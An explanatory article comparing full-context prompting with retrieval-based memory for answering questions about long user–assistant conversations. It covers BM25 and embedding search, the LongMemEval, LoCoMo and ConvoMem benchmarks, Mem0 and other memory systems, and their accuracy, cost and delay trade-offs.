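# Full-Context Prompting and Retrieval-Based Memory for Long Dialogues

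## How a model is given a long conversation

Full-context prompting and retrieval-based memory are two ways of having a language model answer questions about a long conversation, such as several months of chat between a person and an assistant. In full-context prompting, the whole transcript goes into the prompt (the text the model receives) along with the question. In retrieval-based memory, a program stores the transcript, or notes on it, outside the prompt. When a question arrives, the program searches the stored text and gives the model only the results, along with the question. Which method gives better answers depends on the length of the history, the model, the kind of question and how the program processed the text before storing it.

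Both methods exist because a language model retains nothing between requests. Training sets the model's internal numbers, and later conversations do not change them. A chat application appears to remember the previous message only because it sends that message again. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide to its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so a developer's program has to send the full history with each new message to continue a conversation. OpenAI describes its own text requests as "independent and stateless".

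Models read text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word, but the ratio varies by model. AI Toolbox, a third-party site that cites Anthropic's documentation, puts recent Claude models at about 0.555 words per token, so the same transcript can take a third more tokens in one model than in another. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the model's own response towards it. Windows have become large. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

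Resending the conversation with every request adds up. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the hundredth request carries about 50,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together carry about 2.5 million. Some providers now store the conversation on their own servers, so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still processes it each time. In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes the company's rule that it bills all earlier tokens in such a conversation as input. Prompt caching, a discount on input tokens when a prompt begins with text the provider has recently processed, reduces the bill but doesn't shorten the prompt.

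A turn is one message from the user or the assistant. A session is a single sitting made of many turns, usually with a date. The reader is the model that writes the answer from the context it receives. This term distinguishes it from other models that a memory system may use to extract facts, rank search results or grade answers.

### The whole transcript in one prompt

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 test questions about chats between a user and an assistant. Each question has its own history of dated sessions. One question is "How long is my daily commute to work?" The user had mentioned on 22 May 2023, while talking about audiobooks, that the commute takes 45 minutes each way. The question comes eight days later, with sessions on unrelated topics in between.

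In the full-context version of the test, the prompt starts with an instruction to answer from the relevant parts of the chats that follow. It then gives all the sessions in order with their dates, followed by the current date and the question. In a second version of the instruction, Wu and colleagues ask the model to extract the relevant information first and then reason over it. The dates matter less for this question than for others, but they would determine the answer if the user had moved house in April and mentioned two different commutes.

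This is hard because only a small part of the prompt is useful. A cleaned copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, pairs each full prompt with a short one that contains only the evidence. The full prompts run from 109,000 to 115,000 tokens and the short ones from 67 to 874. For one question about clothes to collect from a shop, the full prompt has 113,933 tokens and the short one has 320. Text that the question does not need is contextual noise. The worst noise is distractors, passages that look as though they might answer the question but do not. Long prompts are hard to read partly because they contain more noise, including more distractors.

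### Building the store

A retrieval system does part of its work before anyone asks a question. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into construction, retrieval and answering, and most published systems fit that scheme.

In the simplest construction, raw-history retrieval, a program cuts the transcript into chunks and stores them unchanged. Zhou and colleagues try storing every turn as its own chunk, storing only the user's turns, and joining each user turn to the reply that follows it. A search can match a single turn precisely, but the turn may mean little on its own (e.g. "yes, the second one"). A pair of turns or a whole session keeps more context but also includes more irrelevant text.

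Memory construction goes further and has a model rewrite the history. Wu and colleagues prompt the model to extract every personal detail, event and preference of the user, each in one simple sentence with names in place of pronouns. From the audiobook session it might produce "The user's daily commute takes 45 minutes each way". Such a sentence is short and easy to find. But the model writes it before later questions are asked, so it may omit details they require, and those details are lost unless the system also keeps the original. Wu and colleagues give their extractor only the user's messages, so it does not record a restaurant that the assistant recommended. Some systems also revise old entries as new ones arrive, which keeps the store tidy but can damage correct entries.

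The commute question, on which Vectorize has published a run of its memory system, Hindsight, shows how this can go wrong. In the original chat, the assistant wrongly referred to the user's 45-minute commute as an hour long. Hindsight's search returned 60 notes. The first gives the 45 minutes and the second gives the assistant's hour. The fifth, about the user's taste for audiobooks, mentions "their hour-long commute each way" as though the user had said it, so the rewriting step had turned the assistant's mistake into a fact about the user. Notes further down the list cover leather boots, getting around Melbourne without a car, and climate policy in the Maldives. The reader still answered correctly, and its reasoning identified the conflict and favored the user's own statement.

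### Scoring and choosing

When the question arrives, the system scores every stored item against it. The older method matches words. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word *t* that the question *q* shares with an item *d*:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length(d) / average length)]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the item. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few items contain and close to zero for words that nearly all of them contain. In the commute question, "commute" therefore adds a lot to the score and "my" adds almost nothing. The constant k₁ (usually about 1.5) limits the gain from repeating a word, and b (usually 0.75) keeps long items from scoring higher merely because they contain more words. BM25 is fast and works well for names and numbers, but it fails on paraphrase.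 If the user had written "I'm on the train for 45 minutes every morning", the item would share no informative word with the question.

Embeddings deal with paraphrase. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and its training pushes texts of similar meaning towards similar directions. The system computes the vectors of all stored items in advance and the vector of the question when it arrives. It then compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

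cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. With toy vectors of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and an item at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while the same question and an item at (4, −3) score 0. The train sentence would probably score well against the commute question, and so would the assistant's remark about an hour-long commute, because similarity measures what a text is about and not whether it is true.

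Many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings. Zhou and colleagues score each item by adding 1 / (60 + its position) from each list. This favors items that rank well in both lists and avoids comparing BM25 scores with cosines.

The system then gives the model the k highest-ranked items (the top k). The amount of text varies even when k is fixed, since ten whole sessions are far longer than ten one-sentence facts. Zhou and colleagues therefore also test token budgets, adding items in rank order until the next one would not fit.

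After scoring, a system may use a slower model to rerank a shortlist by reading the question together with each candidate. HyperMem, one of the memory systems in their comparison, starts with 100 candidates and reranks them down to 10 topics, 10 episodes and 30 facts. A reranker can move up an item that the first search ranked fortieth, but it can't recover one that missed the shortlist. The remaining items and their dates go into a prompt much like the full-context one, and the reader model answers the question.

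### Following links

Graph memory stores connections between items and uses them in the search. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the variants in *Does Memory Need Graphs?*. The nodes may be chunks, sentences or entities such as people and places. The links may record that two texts are similar, that one event followed or caused another, or that two entities have a named relation. Retrieval begins as before, by embedding the question and taking the most similar nodes. It then follows the links from those nodes, usually one step, adds the neighbours and limits the collection to a maximum size.

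Suppose the user mentions in March that Rachel is their manager, says in May that Rachel recommended a podcast, and later asks which podcast their manager recommended. A search for "manager" easily finds the March session. The May session does not contain that word and may rank below every other conversation about podcasts. If both sessions link to a node for Rachel, the system can get from the March session to the May session in one step. The same links also lead to everything else the user said about Rachel, so a graph system depends heavily on how it ranks and trims the results.

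### Where answers get lost

A little arithmetic makes the two methods comparable. Let *s* be the chance that construction keeps the evidence for a question, *r* the chance that retrieval returns evidence the store does hold, and *u* the chance that the reader answers correctly from the context it gets. Then, roughly:

accuracy with retrieval ≈ s × r × u(chunks)

accuracy with full context = u(history)

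The two values of *u* describe the same reader given either the retrieved chunks or the whole history. Suppose construction keeps the evidence 95% of the time (*s*), retrieval returns it 90% of the time (*r*), and the reader gets 90% of answers right from the chunks. Retrieval then scores 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77. With the same memory system, it loses to full context if the reader scores 0.82 on the whole history, and wins easily if the reader scores 0.5. Retrieval wins when *s* × *r* is larger than *u*(history) / *u*(chunks), so the better a model handles long prompts, the closer to perfect the store and the search have to be. Raw-history retrieval has *s* equal to 1 by definition, which raises its score in this example to 0.81, just below the stronger reader's 0.82 with full context.

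*r* is much lower for questions that need several pieces of evidence. Some questions in LongMemEval draw on as many as six sessions. If retrieval finds each of six items independently with probability 0.9, it finds all six only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. To find all six 90% of the time, it would need a probability of about 0.98 for each. If the six items are in six different chunks and *k* is five, *r* is zero however good the search is. Full context always includes all six, although the reader still has to find them.

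These products assume independence, and real questions break that assumption in both directions. Six doctor's appointments described in similar words will tend to be retrieved together or not at all, so 53% is too low. Questions that are hard for one stage may also be hard for the other. If half the questions have r = u = 1 and the other half have r = u = 0.2, both averages are 0.6 and their product is 0.36, but the true accuracy is 0.52. The formula also leaves out correct answers given without the evidence. These matter for questions about things the user never mentioned, where the correct response is to say so and an empty search result may even help. The calculations are useful for finding where accuracy is lost, but they don't predict exact scores well.

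Oracle retrieval separates the terms by replacing the search with a perfect choice of evidence. It uses gold evidence, the turns or sessions that the benchmark's makers have labelled as containing what each question needs. With the original text of that evidence in the prompt, *s* and *r* are both 1 and any remaining error comes from the reader. For a memory system, Zhou and colleagues trace each labelled turn to the stored items that came from it and supply those items, which sets *r* to 1 and leaves s × u. In the example above, supplying the original text would give 0.90, supplying the stored items would give 0.855 and the working system would give 0.77, so construction would account for a loss of 4.5 points and retrieval for about 8.5. The retrieval loss includes more than missed evidence, because a real search also returns chunks the question does not need, and these can lower *u*. Testers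 measure *r* without a reader by using recall@k, the share of the gold evidence that appears among the top k items.

### Marking the answers

Such figures also depend on how answers are graded. Many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a model that receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and marks the response right or wrong. The test by Wu and colleagues uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, with different instructions for different kinds of question. The judge accepts a count of days that is off by one, and it rejects an answer that gives only part of the required information. Wu and colleagues checked it against human experts on 30 questions of each type, using answers from two models, and it agreed with the experts on at least 90% of the answers for each question type and model.

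The older measure is F1, which counts shared words. Precision is the fraction of the response's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the fraction of the reference's words that occur in the response, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "45 minutes each way", the response "Your daily commute takes 45 minutes each way" has a precision of 4/8 and a recall of 4/4, for an F1 of 0.67. The response "60 minutes each way" has a precision and recall of 3/4, for an F1 of 0.75. The wrong answer scores higher because it is shorter. F1 takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it gives lower scores to models that answer in full sentences, and an F1 score from one experiment cannot be compared with a judge's accuracy from another.

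## LoCoMo: whole transcripts against memory systems at about 16,000 tokens

LoCoMo, short for Long-term Conversational Memory, is one of the most widely used tests of memory systems. Its dialogues are short enough for any recent model to read whole, so full context is a natural reference point for the systems tested on it. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, produced ten dialogues, each between two invented people who talk over several months. Two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo played the parts, each with a persona and a timeline of up to 25 connected life events, such as getting a dog and then arranging a playdate with the neighbour's dog. Human annotators then edited nearly 15% of the turns, mainly to fix inconsistencies. The average dialogue has 588 turns, 27 sessions and 16,618 tokens.

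Other token counts for the same dialogues differ a lot. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) gives 9,000 in its description of the data, but its full-context prompts average about 23,000. *DYCP* (2026) gives 25,750. Tokenizers differ between models, and teams probably also differ in whether they include dates, speaker names and image captions.

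The benchmark has 1,986 questions of five kinds. Single-hop questions can be answered from one session, while multi-hop questions require several. Temporal questions depend on dates. Open-domain questions require combining the dialogue with general knowledge, e.g. whether Caroline, who collects classic children's books, would be likely to own Dr. Seuss books. Adversarial questions have no answer in the dialogue, although their wording often resembles something in it, and the correct response is to say that the information is missing.

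Many papers, including *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), drop the adversarial questions and score the other 1,540, of which 841 are single-hop, 321 temporal, 282 multi-hop and 96 open-domain. One reason, given in *The Sleeping Agent* (2026), is that the usual rule awards a point whenever the model replies that no information is available, so a system can score well by throwing text away. Maharana and colleagues' own results show this effect. When they raised GPT-3.5-turbo's context from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, its overall F1 rose from 23.9 to 35.9, but its F1 on adversarial questions fell from 34.8 to 14.8.

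In those 2024 tests, retrieval did better than the long prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 43.3 when it read only the five most relevant "observations", short statements about the speakers that a model had written from the dialogue. GPT-4-turbo, the best long-context model, scored 51.6, and humans scored 87.9.

### Mem0 and the full-context row

Mem0 is a memory system from the company of the same name. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe two phases that run after each exchange. In the extraction phase, GPT-4o mini reads the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and lists the facts worth keeping. In the update phase, the system finds the ten stored facts most similar to each new one, and GPT-4o mini chooses one of four operations:

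- ADD stores the new fact.
- UPDATE adds detail to an existing fact.
- DELETE removes a fact that the new one contradicts.
- NOOP leaves the store as it is.

Suppose the store contains "the user is vegetarian". If the user mentions also avoiding dairy, the right choice is UPDATE. If the user later reports eating chicken again, the right choice is DELETE, and the system can no longer answer questions about what the user used to eat. To answer a question, Mem0 retrieves the facts closest to it in meaning and passes them to the reader model. A second version adds a graph memory, which marks outdated relations as invalid instead of deleting them.

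Chhikara and colleagues tested both versions on the 1,540 questions in April 2025, with an LLM judge. The highest accuracy in their results belongs to full context:

| Method | Tokens given to the reader | Median response time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 26,031 | 9.87 s | 72.90% |
| Mem0 with graph | 3,616 | 1.09 s | 68.44% |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 0.71 s | 66.88% |
| Raw-history retrieval, best setting | about 512 | 0.80 s | 60.97% |

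They call the advantage of full context slight and emphasize the large savings in time and tokens from using a memory system. Still, the six-point advantage is about 93 questions. Their raw-history baseline is also weak because it retrieves only one or two chunks, which can be too few for a question whose evidence is spread across three sessions.

The paper almost certainly mislabels three of its four question-type columns. It lists Mem0's scores as 67.13 for single-hop, 51.15 for multi-hop, 72.93 for open-domain and 55.51 for temporal questions. Weighted by the number of questions of each type, these average 62.1, but the published overall score is 66.88. The average is exactly 66.88 if the "open domain" column holds the 841 single-hop questions, "single hop" holds the 282 multi-hop questions and "multi-hop" holds the 96 open-domain questions. The same change also reproduces the overall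 scores for the graph version and for Zep, a rival system. With the headings corrected, Mem0 scores 73% on single-hop questions and 67% on multi-hop ones, and the graph version helps with single-hop questions but not multi-hop ones.

### What construction loses and what the whole transcript costs

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFact*, separated construction losses from retrieval losses by removing the search. They gave the reader each system's entire store, with no retrieval, and compared the answers with those the same reader gave from the transcript. They also ran an oracle condition in which the reader received only the gold sessions, complete and unedited. Some of their results with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, are as follows (accuracy in %):

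| What the reader received | Tokens | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Temporal | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 20,441 | 92.2 | 78.7 | 66.4 | 81.7 |
| Gold sessions only | not given | 93.2 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 87.2 |
| Mem0's entire store | 6,774 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 49.8 | 63.4 |
| SimpleMem's entire store | 10,581 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.1 |
| Memora's entire store | 39,601 | 90.8 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 84.1 |

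All seven existing systems that Huang and colleagues tested scored below the transcript on single-hop questions. Search failures can't explain this, because the test involved no search. The notes may omit details or, as they illustrate, keep two statements but lose the connection between them. They add that the notes may also be hard for the reader to use, which this test cannot distinguish from missing information. With GPT-4.1-mini as the reader instead, one of the seven systems, Memora, scored 90.5% on single-hop questions, compared with 89.8% for the transcript.

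Construction accounts for nearly all of the gap between Mem0 and the full transcript. With Qwen3.5-27B, Mem0 scored 62.9% using its normal search and 63.4% with its entire store in the prompt. By the earlier formula, perfect search would have added about half a point, while the total shortfall was almost 19 points.

Rewriting can also help with temporal questions. With Qwen3.5-27B, six of the seven stores beat the transcript on these questions, some by more than 13 points. A likely reason is that some of these systems convert expressions such as "last Saturday" into calendar dates when they write their notes, so the model answering the question doesn't have to work out the date. GPT-4.1-mini gained much less. It scored 80.1% on temporal questions from the transcript alone, and only two stores did better.

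Replacing the full transcript with only the gold sessions raised accuracy on every multi-session and temporal comparison that Huang and colleagues made on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, although the gold sessions contain nothing that the transcript lacks. The gains ranged from 4.61 points on LoCoMo's multi-hop questions to 17.44 points on its temporal questions, both with Qwen3.5-27B. The same model gained only one point on single-hop questions. At this length, the unneeded sessions hardly affect simple lookups, but they considerably reduce accuracy when the model has to work out when something happened. No real search picks the gold sessions perfectly, so these gains are an upper estimate of what better retrieval of whole sessions could achieve.

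Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) attribute more of the errors to search. They crossed three ways of writing memories (raw chunks, facts in the style of Mem0, and summaries) with three ways of searching them. Average accuracy on LoCoMo ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across the search methods, but varied by only 3 to 8 points across the ways of writing. The two findings are compatible, because how well an item was written makes no difference when the search misses it. A weak search therefore hides construction losses, which Huang and colleagues made visible by removing the search.

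### Weak readers and strong readers

Terranova and colleagues compared methods on three small instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. They scored answers by F1 and included the adversarial questions. They tested full context, retrieval of the ten most similar turns from the raw history, and A-Mem, in which a model writes keywords, tags and links for every turn. They also tested raw-history retrieval with "episodic memory" added. The model first answers the questions about one dialogue, sees the correct answers and writes a short reflection on each attempt. The prompt for each later question then includes the three most similar past questions with their reflections.

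The best method depended on the model:

- With Llama, full context won all four categories of answerable question, and the best memory method reached only 41% to 60% of its F1.
- With Qwen, raw-history retrieval beat full context in all five categories, although both scored poorly on the answerable questions.
- With GPT-4o mini, retrieval with episodic memory matched or beat full context in four categories and fell four points short in the fifth. It used 969 tokens per question and full context used 23,132.

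The GPT-4o mini result is the strongest evidence for memory here, but the comparison isn't quite even because the episodic method used correct answers from one dialogue and the full-context prompt contained no such examples. Some of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer scores well, since F1 rewards exact wording. Terranova and colleagues conclude that more capable models can use more complex memory. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing instruction-tuned models with untuned ones, which handled A-Mem badly. GPT-4o mini, the strongest reader they tried, did worse with A-Mem than with raw-history retrieval in every category.

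The August 2026 preprint *Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* has the result most favorable to simple search. It compares seven strategies: full context, truncation, a running summary, notes that only accumulate, slots that hold the latest value of each fact, BM25, and slots combined with BM25. BM25 answered 63 of 160 LoCoMo questions correctly (39.4%), against 49 (30.6%) for full context, and cost 4.8% as much. A paired sign test, which uses only the questions where the two methods differ, gives p = 0.09, meaning that a gap this large would appear about one time in eleven if the methods were equally good. By the preprint's estimate, confirming the difference would take about 360 to 430 questions.

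The preprint's abstract does not name the reader model. Its full-context score of 30.6% is far below the 73% to 84% in the tests above, which suggests a weak reader, a strict judge or a harder selection of questions. The result is good evidence that BM25 can match full context cheaply with that model, but poor evidence about strong models. Across all 281 multi-hop questions the preprint examines, BM25 found only about 13% of the gold turns. On LongMemEval questions about time, several sessions or missing information, it scored 10.2 points below full context, a significant difference.

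In the same preprint, fact slots scored 37.5% on questions about updated information when an 8-billion-parameter model extracted the facts, while retrieval scored 73.6%. A 70-billion-parameter extractor raised the slots' score by 29.2 points, but the method then cost 1.8 times as much as full context. Building a good store can cost more than the long prompts it replaces, at least when the history is short and few questions follow.

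*MINDSET* (2026) reports an even lower relative score for long prompts. On single-hop questions, its long-context baseline scored 0.12, compared with 0.27 for vector retrieval. On adversarial questions, the long-context baseline scored higher, at 0.91 compared with 0.77. A model that often declines to answer would produce this pattern, since declining earns full marks on adversarial questions and nothing on the others.

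Other comparisons with newer or larger models favor the transcript. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini recalled facts better from full histories than through a memory system built on Mem0. *BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found the same on medical conversations, using 325 questions from a different benchmark, RealMem. Full context gave a perfect answer more often than all four memory methods, by 10 percentage points over A-Mem, 32 over Mem0, 37 over LightMem and 39 over raw-history retrieval. Full context answered 55 questions perfectly that A-Mem did not, and A-Mem answered 22 perfectly that full context did not.

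Li and colleagues also checked what happened when a memory method had retrieved all the labelled evidence. A-Mem then answered 89% of questions perfectly, Mem0 78%, LightMem 76% and raw-history retrieval 70%, while full context reached 94%. These percentages cover different sets of questions, so they do not measure exactly how much accuracy each method loses. They do suggest that complete evidence is not enough on its own, perhaps because the surrounding conversation helps the reader interpret it. Even here, A-Mem beat full context by 4.9 points with Qwen3-30B in a category called proactive alignment, and LightMem beat it by 5.7 points with Qwen3-8B.

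### Systems that beat the transcript

By late 2026 at least three memory systems had scored above full context on LoCoMo with the same reader. Huang and colleagues ran the comparisons for Memora and their own ContextFact, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the one for their own system in *CueMem*.

| System | Reader | Tokens given to the reader | System | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextFact | Qwen3.5-27B | 2,907 | 86.5% | 81.7% |
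| ContextFact | GPT-4.1-mini | 4,139 | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Memora | Qwen3.5-27B | 14,156 | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Memora | GPT-4.1-mini | 12,262 | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| CueMem | Llama 3.3 70B | about 2,000 | 81.1% | 80.2% |

ContextFact and CueMem both return to the original dialogue after extracting facts from it. CueMem converts each turn into short subject-relation-object statements, which it uses only for retrieval. When a statement matches the question, CueMem fetches the turn it came from, adds neighbouring and related turns, and gives the reader the original words. ContextFact stores each fact with the reasons, circumstances and outcome needed to understand it, even when these come from separate turns. It also rereads the source dialogue to write a page on each recurring person, object or project. Before these steps, fixed rules add calendar dates next to expressions such as "last week".

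With Qwen3.5-27B, ContextFact answered 74 more questions correctly than full context. Temporal questions account for 72 of these, so the dates seem to matter a great deal. ContextFact also gained 15 on multi-hop questions but lost 14 on single-hop questions, so the transcript is still slightly better for simple lookups.

CueMem's margin is only 0.9 points, or 14 questions. Its main advantage is that it matches the transcript with a tenth of the tokens. Wang and colleagues measured about 3.4 seconds per question for CueMem, including the search, and 5.95 seconds for the full history.

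### Problems with the scores

Margins of one to five points are hard to interpret because the answer key has errors. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) lists 99 wrong reference answers among the 1,540, or 6.4%. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker only says "this beauty" and the image caption mentions a red sports car. The model name appears only in the search terms used to find the picture. Another gives the date of "last Saturday" as a Sunday. In 24 cases the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. Penfield Labs puts the maximum score for a perfect system at about 93.6%.

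Errors like these lower the scores of all accurate systems similarly, so they cannot explain the 19-point gap between Mem0 and the transcript in Huang and colleagues' test, but they could easily reverse a difference of 14 questions.

A second problem is that the judge accepts many wrong answers. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every question, on the right topic but without the right details, and GPT-4o mini with the usual grading instructions accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, so its main weakness was vague answers. The instructions partly explain this. The version that Huang and colleagues reproduce tells the judge to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". A system that finds the right conversation but misses the detail can therefore still be marked correct.

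Huang and colleagues tested ContextFact with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the reader and got 93.96% on LoCoMo, slightly above the supposed maximum. Either the judge accepted some correct answers that contradict the answer key, or the model gave some of the key's wrong answers. In either case, LoCoMo can no longer distinguish between the strongest systems.

Results for the same system also vary widely between papers. Mem0 scored 66.9% in its developers' test with GPT-4o mini, 62.1% in Huang and colleagues' test with GPT-4.1-mini and 44.6% in Wang and colleagues' test with Llama 3.3 70B. It beat raw-history retrieval by six points in its developers' test, where that baseline could return at most two chunks, but trailed it by about two points in Huang and colleagues' test. In Wang and colleagues' test, where the baseline searched individual turns, raw-history retrieval scored 74.3%, almost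 30 points above Mem0.

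## ConvoMem: accuracy, cost and delay as conversations accumulate

LoCoMo's dialogues are all fairly short, so they can't show how the two methods compare as a history grows. In *ConvoMem Benchmark*, Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong (2025) of Salesforce tested histories of 2 to 300 earlier conversations and recorded the accuracy, cost and delay of the answers.

ConvoMem's main argument is that a user's chat history starts empty. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection and adds the results to a prompt, usually works on company documents or web pages, which may hold billions of tokens from the first day. By the paper's estimate, an hour of chat a day for four weeks produces about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of a 1-million-token context window. At that size, methods that would be far too slow on the web are practical. A program can compare the question with every stored item,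 rerank all of them with a slow model, rebuild its index after each conversation, or put the whole history in the prompt.

### The questions

ConvoMem has 75,336 questions in six categories:

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing facts | 18,323 | The user moves a client meeting from Tuesday to Friday and later asks when it is |
| User facts | 16,733 | The user mentions that Emma got into Stanford and later asks which university she attends |
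| Abstention | 14,910 | The user asks for John's phone number, but the chats only give his department |
| Assistant facts | 12,745 | The user asks which project tool the assistant recommended |
| Implicit connections | 7,546 | The user breaks an ankle and weeks later asks what to do at the weekend |
| Preferences | 5,079 | The user praises React, a web programming library, and later asks which framework to use |

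The evidence for each question is in one to six messages, each in a different conversation. About half the questions need only one message. In an example that needs three, the user buys 50 shares, buys 30 more, sells 20, and then asks how many are left.

Language models wrote all the conversations, which have 80 to 120 messages each and feature invented office workers. The same process produced the conversations with evidence and the filler, so writing style doesn't reveal the evidence. Pakhomov and colleagues kept a question only if small models such as GPT-4o mini answered it correctly from the evidence alone at least twice in a row, and could not answer it without the evidence. For questions with several pieces of evidence, they also checked that removing any one piece made them unanswerable. Fewer than 5% of the generated examples passed every check. In the earlier formula, the reader's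 accuracy on the gold evidence is therefore close to 1 by design, so errors in the full-context test come mostly from the length of the prompt.

Results can be imprecise despite the number of questions, because the test program can stop a run early. Its conditions for stopping include at least 50 correct answers at each history length and a steady fall in accuracy as histories get longer. At 63% accuracy, 50 correct answers would mean about 80 questions and a margin of error of about 11 points. Stopping when the expected decline appears may also make the decline look smoother than it is.

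### Full context against Mem0

The full-context reader was mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced Google model. The comparison system was Mem0, which stores extracted facts.

| Questions | Full context | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| User facts, shortest histories | 94.7% | 77.5% |
| User facts, 300 conversations, one piece of evidence | about 84% | 61% |
| User facts, 300 conversations, three pieces | about 75% | 38% |
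| User facts, 300 conversations, six pieces | about 83% | 25% |
| Preferences, all lengths | 77–90% | 30–45% |
| Implicit connections, all lengths | 63–82% | 25–45% |

The abstract reports 30–45% accuracy for Mem0 and 70–82% for full context. Mem0's range is for the hardest categories, preferences and implicit connections. On simple user facts, Mem0 did much better but still trailed full context by 15 to 25 points at every length.

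Implicit connections are hard to find with any search that ranks by similarity. The question "What should I do this weekend to relax?" has almost nothing in common with a message about slipping on ice and breaking an ankle, so that message may rank below dozens of chats about weekends and hobbies.

Mem0's accuracy falls sharply when a question needs several pieces of evidence, but less than it would if Mem0 retrieved each fact independently. With an independent 61% chance of supplying each fact, it would supply all three facts 23% of the time and all six facts 5% of the time, but it scored 38% and 25%. Related facts probably tend to be retrieved together, as with the doctor's appointments in the earlier example, and the judge may have accepted some lucky answers.

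The comparison in ConvoMem includes only one memory system, Mem0, and no retrieval from the raw history, so it doesn't fully test the subtitle's claim that the first 150 conversations "don't need RAG". On LoCoMo, Wang and colleagues found that searching individual turns scored almost 30 points above Mem0. ConvoMem is good evidence that full context beats Mem0's extracted facts on short histories, but it can't show that full context beats a good search of the original text.

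Accuracy also depended heavily on which model read the history. With 300 conversations and six pieces of evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.4%, Flash 83.4% and the cheapest model, Flash Lite, 52.2%. On implicit connections, Pro was only 2.3 points ahead of Flash, while Flash Lite was almost 24 points behind it. Pakhomov and colleagues conclude that a mid-priced model is good enough for this task but the cheapest tier is not. That conclusion applies to the 2025 models they tested.

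### Extracting from blocks of ten

Pakhomov and colleagues also tested a method that falls between the two. When a question arrives, a program divides the history into blocks of ten conversations and has a model extract the relevant information from each block. A final call answers from the combined extracts. Unlike Mem0's extractor, the model is given the question along with the conversations. The drawback is that a model must read the entire history for every question, which takes 30 extraction calls for 300 conversations.

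On implicit connections with one piece of evidence and 300 conversations, block extraction scored 70.8% and full context scored 63.5%. With two pieces of evidence, block extraction scored 57.7% and full context scored 65.5%.

The likely reason is that a single piece of evidence is easier to find among ten conversations than among 300, while two pieces are usually in different blocks (about 97% of the time if their positions are random). Two separate calls must then each identify one piece as relevant without the other. In one of the benchmark's examples, the user is training for a marathon, has knee pain, and says in a third conversation that the race is six weeks away. A model that reads only the third conversation would probably not connect it with a question about training intensity. If each piece had an independent 71% chance of getting through, both would get through about half the time,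 so a score of 57.7% is not surprising. The full-context reader receives both pieces in one prompt, and its score hardly changed.

A gap of seven or eight points could also be partly noise if these runs stopped near the minimum sample size. Pakhomov and colleagues say that full context overtakes block extraction at roughly 30 to 50 conversations when a question requires two pieces of evidence.

Extraction can save money if a cheap model reads the history. Flash Lite costs about a tenth as much per token as Flash. With Flash Lite as the extractor and Flash writing the answer, block extraction scored 63.4% on single-evidence implicit connections, level with full context. But on preferences, Flash Lite scored only 28.1% when it read the whole history in one pass, compared with 68.0% for Flash as the extractor and 77.3% for full context.

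### Cost, delay and the three thresholds

With 300 conversations, a full-context answer cost about $0.09 and took 23 seconds. Mem0's answers cost between $0.0007 and $0.0015 at every length and took 3 to 7 seconds, so full context cost up to 95 times as much. Full context was faster at first, taking 1 to 2 seconds compared with 3 to 4 for Mem0, because Mem0's search takes time even when there is little to search. Mem0 became faster after 10 to 20 conversations. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, full-context answers took more than 80 seconds at 300 conversations.

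The cost figures are less reliable than the delay figures. Pakhomov and colleagues give Flash's cost at 300 conversations as $0.08 to $0.09 in two places and as $0.0185 in a third. Prompt caching may explain the difference, since they asked many questions about the same history and 85–95% of the repeated text came from the cache. At the lower figure, full context would cost about 12 to 26 times as much as Mem0.

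They propose these ranges:

- For the first 30 or so conversations, full context is best, with reasonable cost and delay.
- From 30 to 150, it still works but becomes expensive.
- From 150 to 300, block extraction is often a good compromise.
- Beyond 300, retrieval is usually the practical choice, despite its lower accuracy.

All three thresholds are judgements about cost and delay. Accuracy gives no reason to switch to Mem0 at any length tested. The thresholds are also approximate, because another passage in the paper calls Mem0 the default choice beyond 50 to 100 conversations. Anyone who can pay more or wait longer could keep using full context past 300 conversations, and so could everyone else if prices fell.

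### Counting the questions until memory pays

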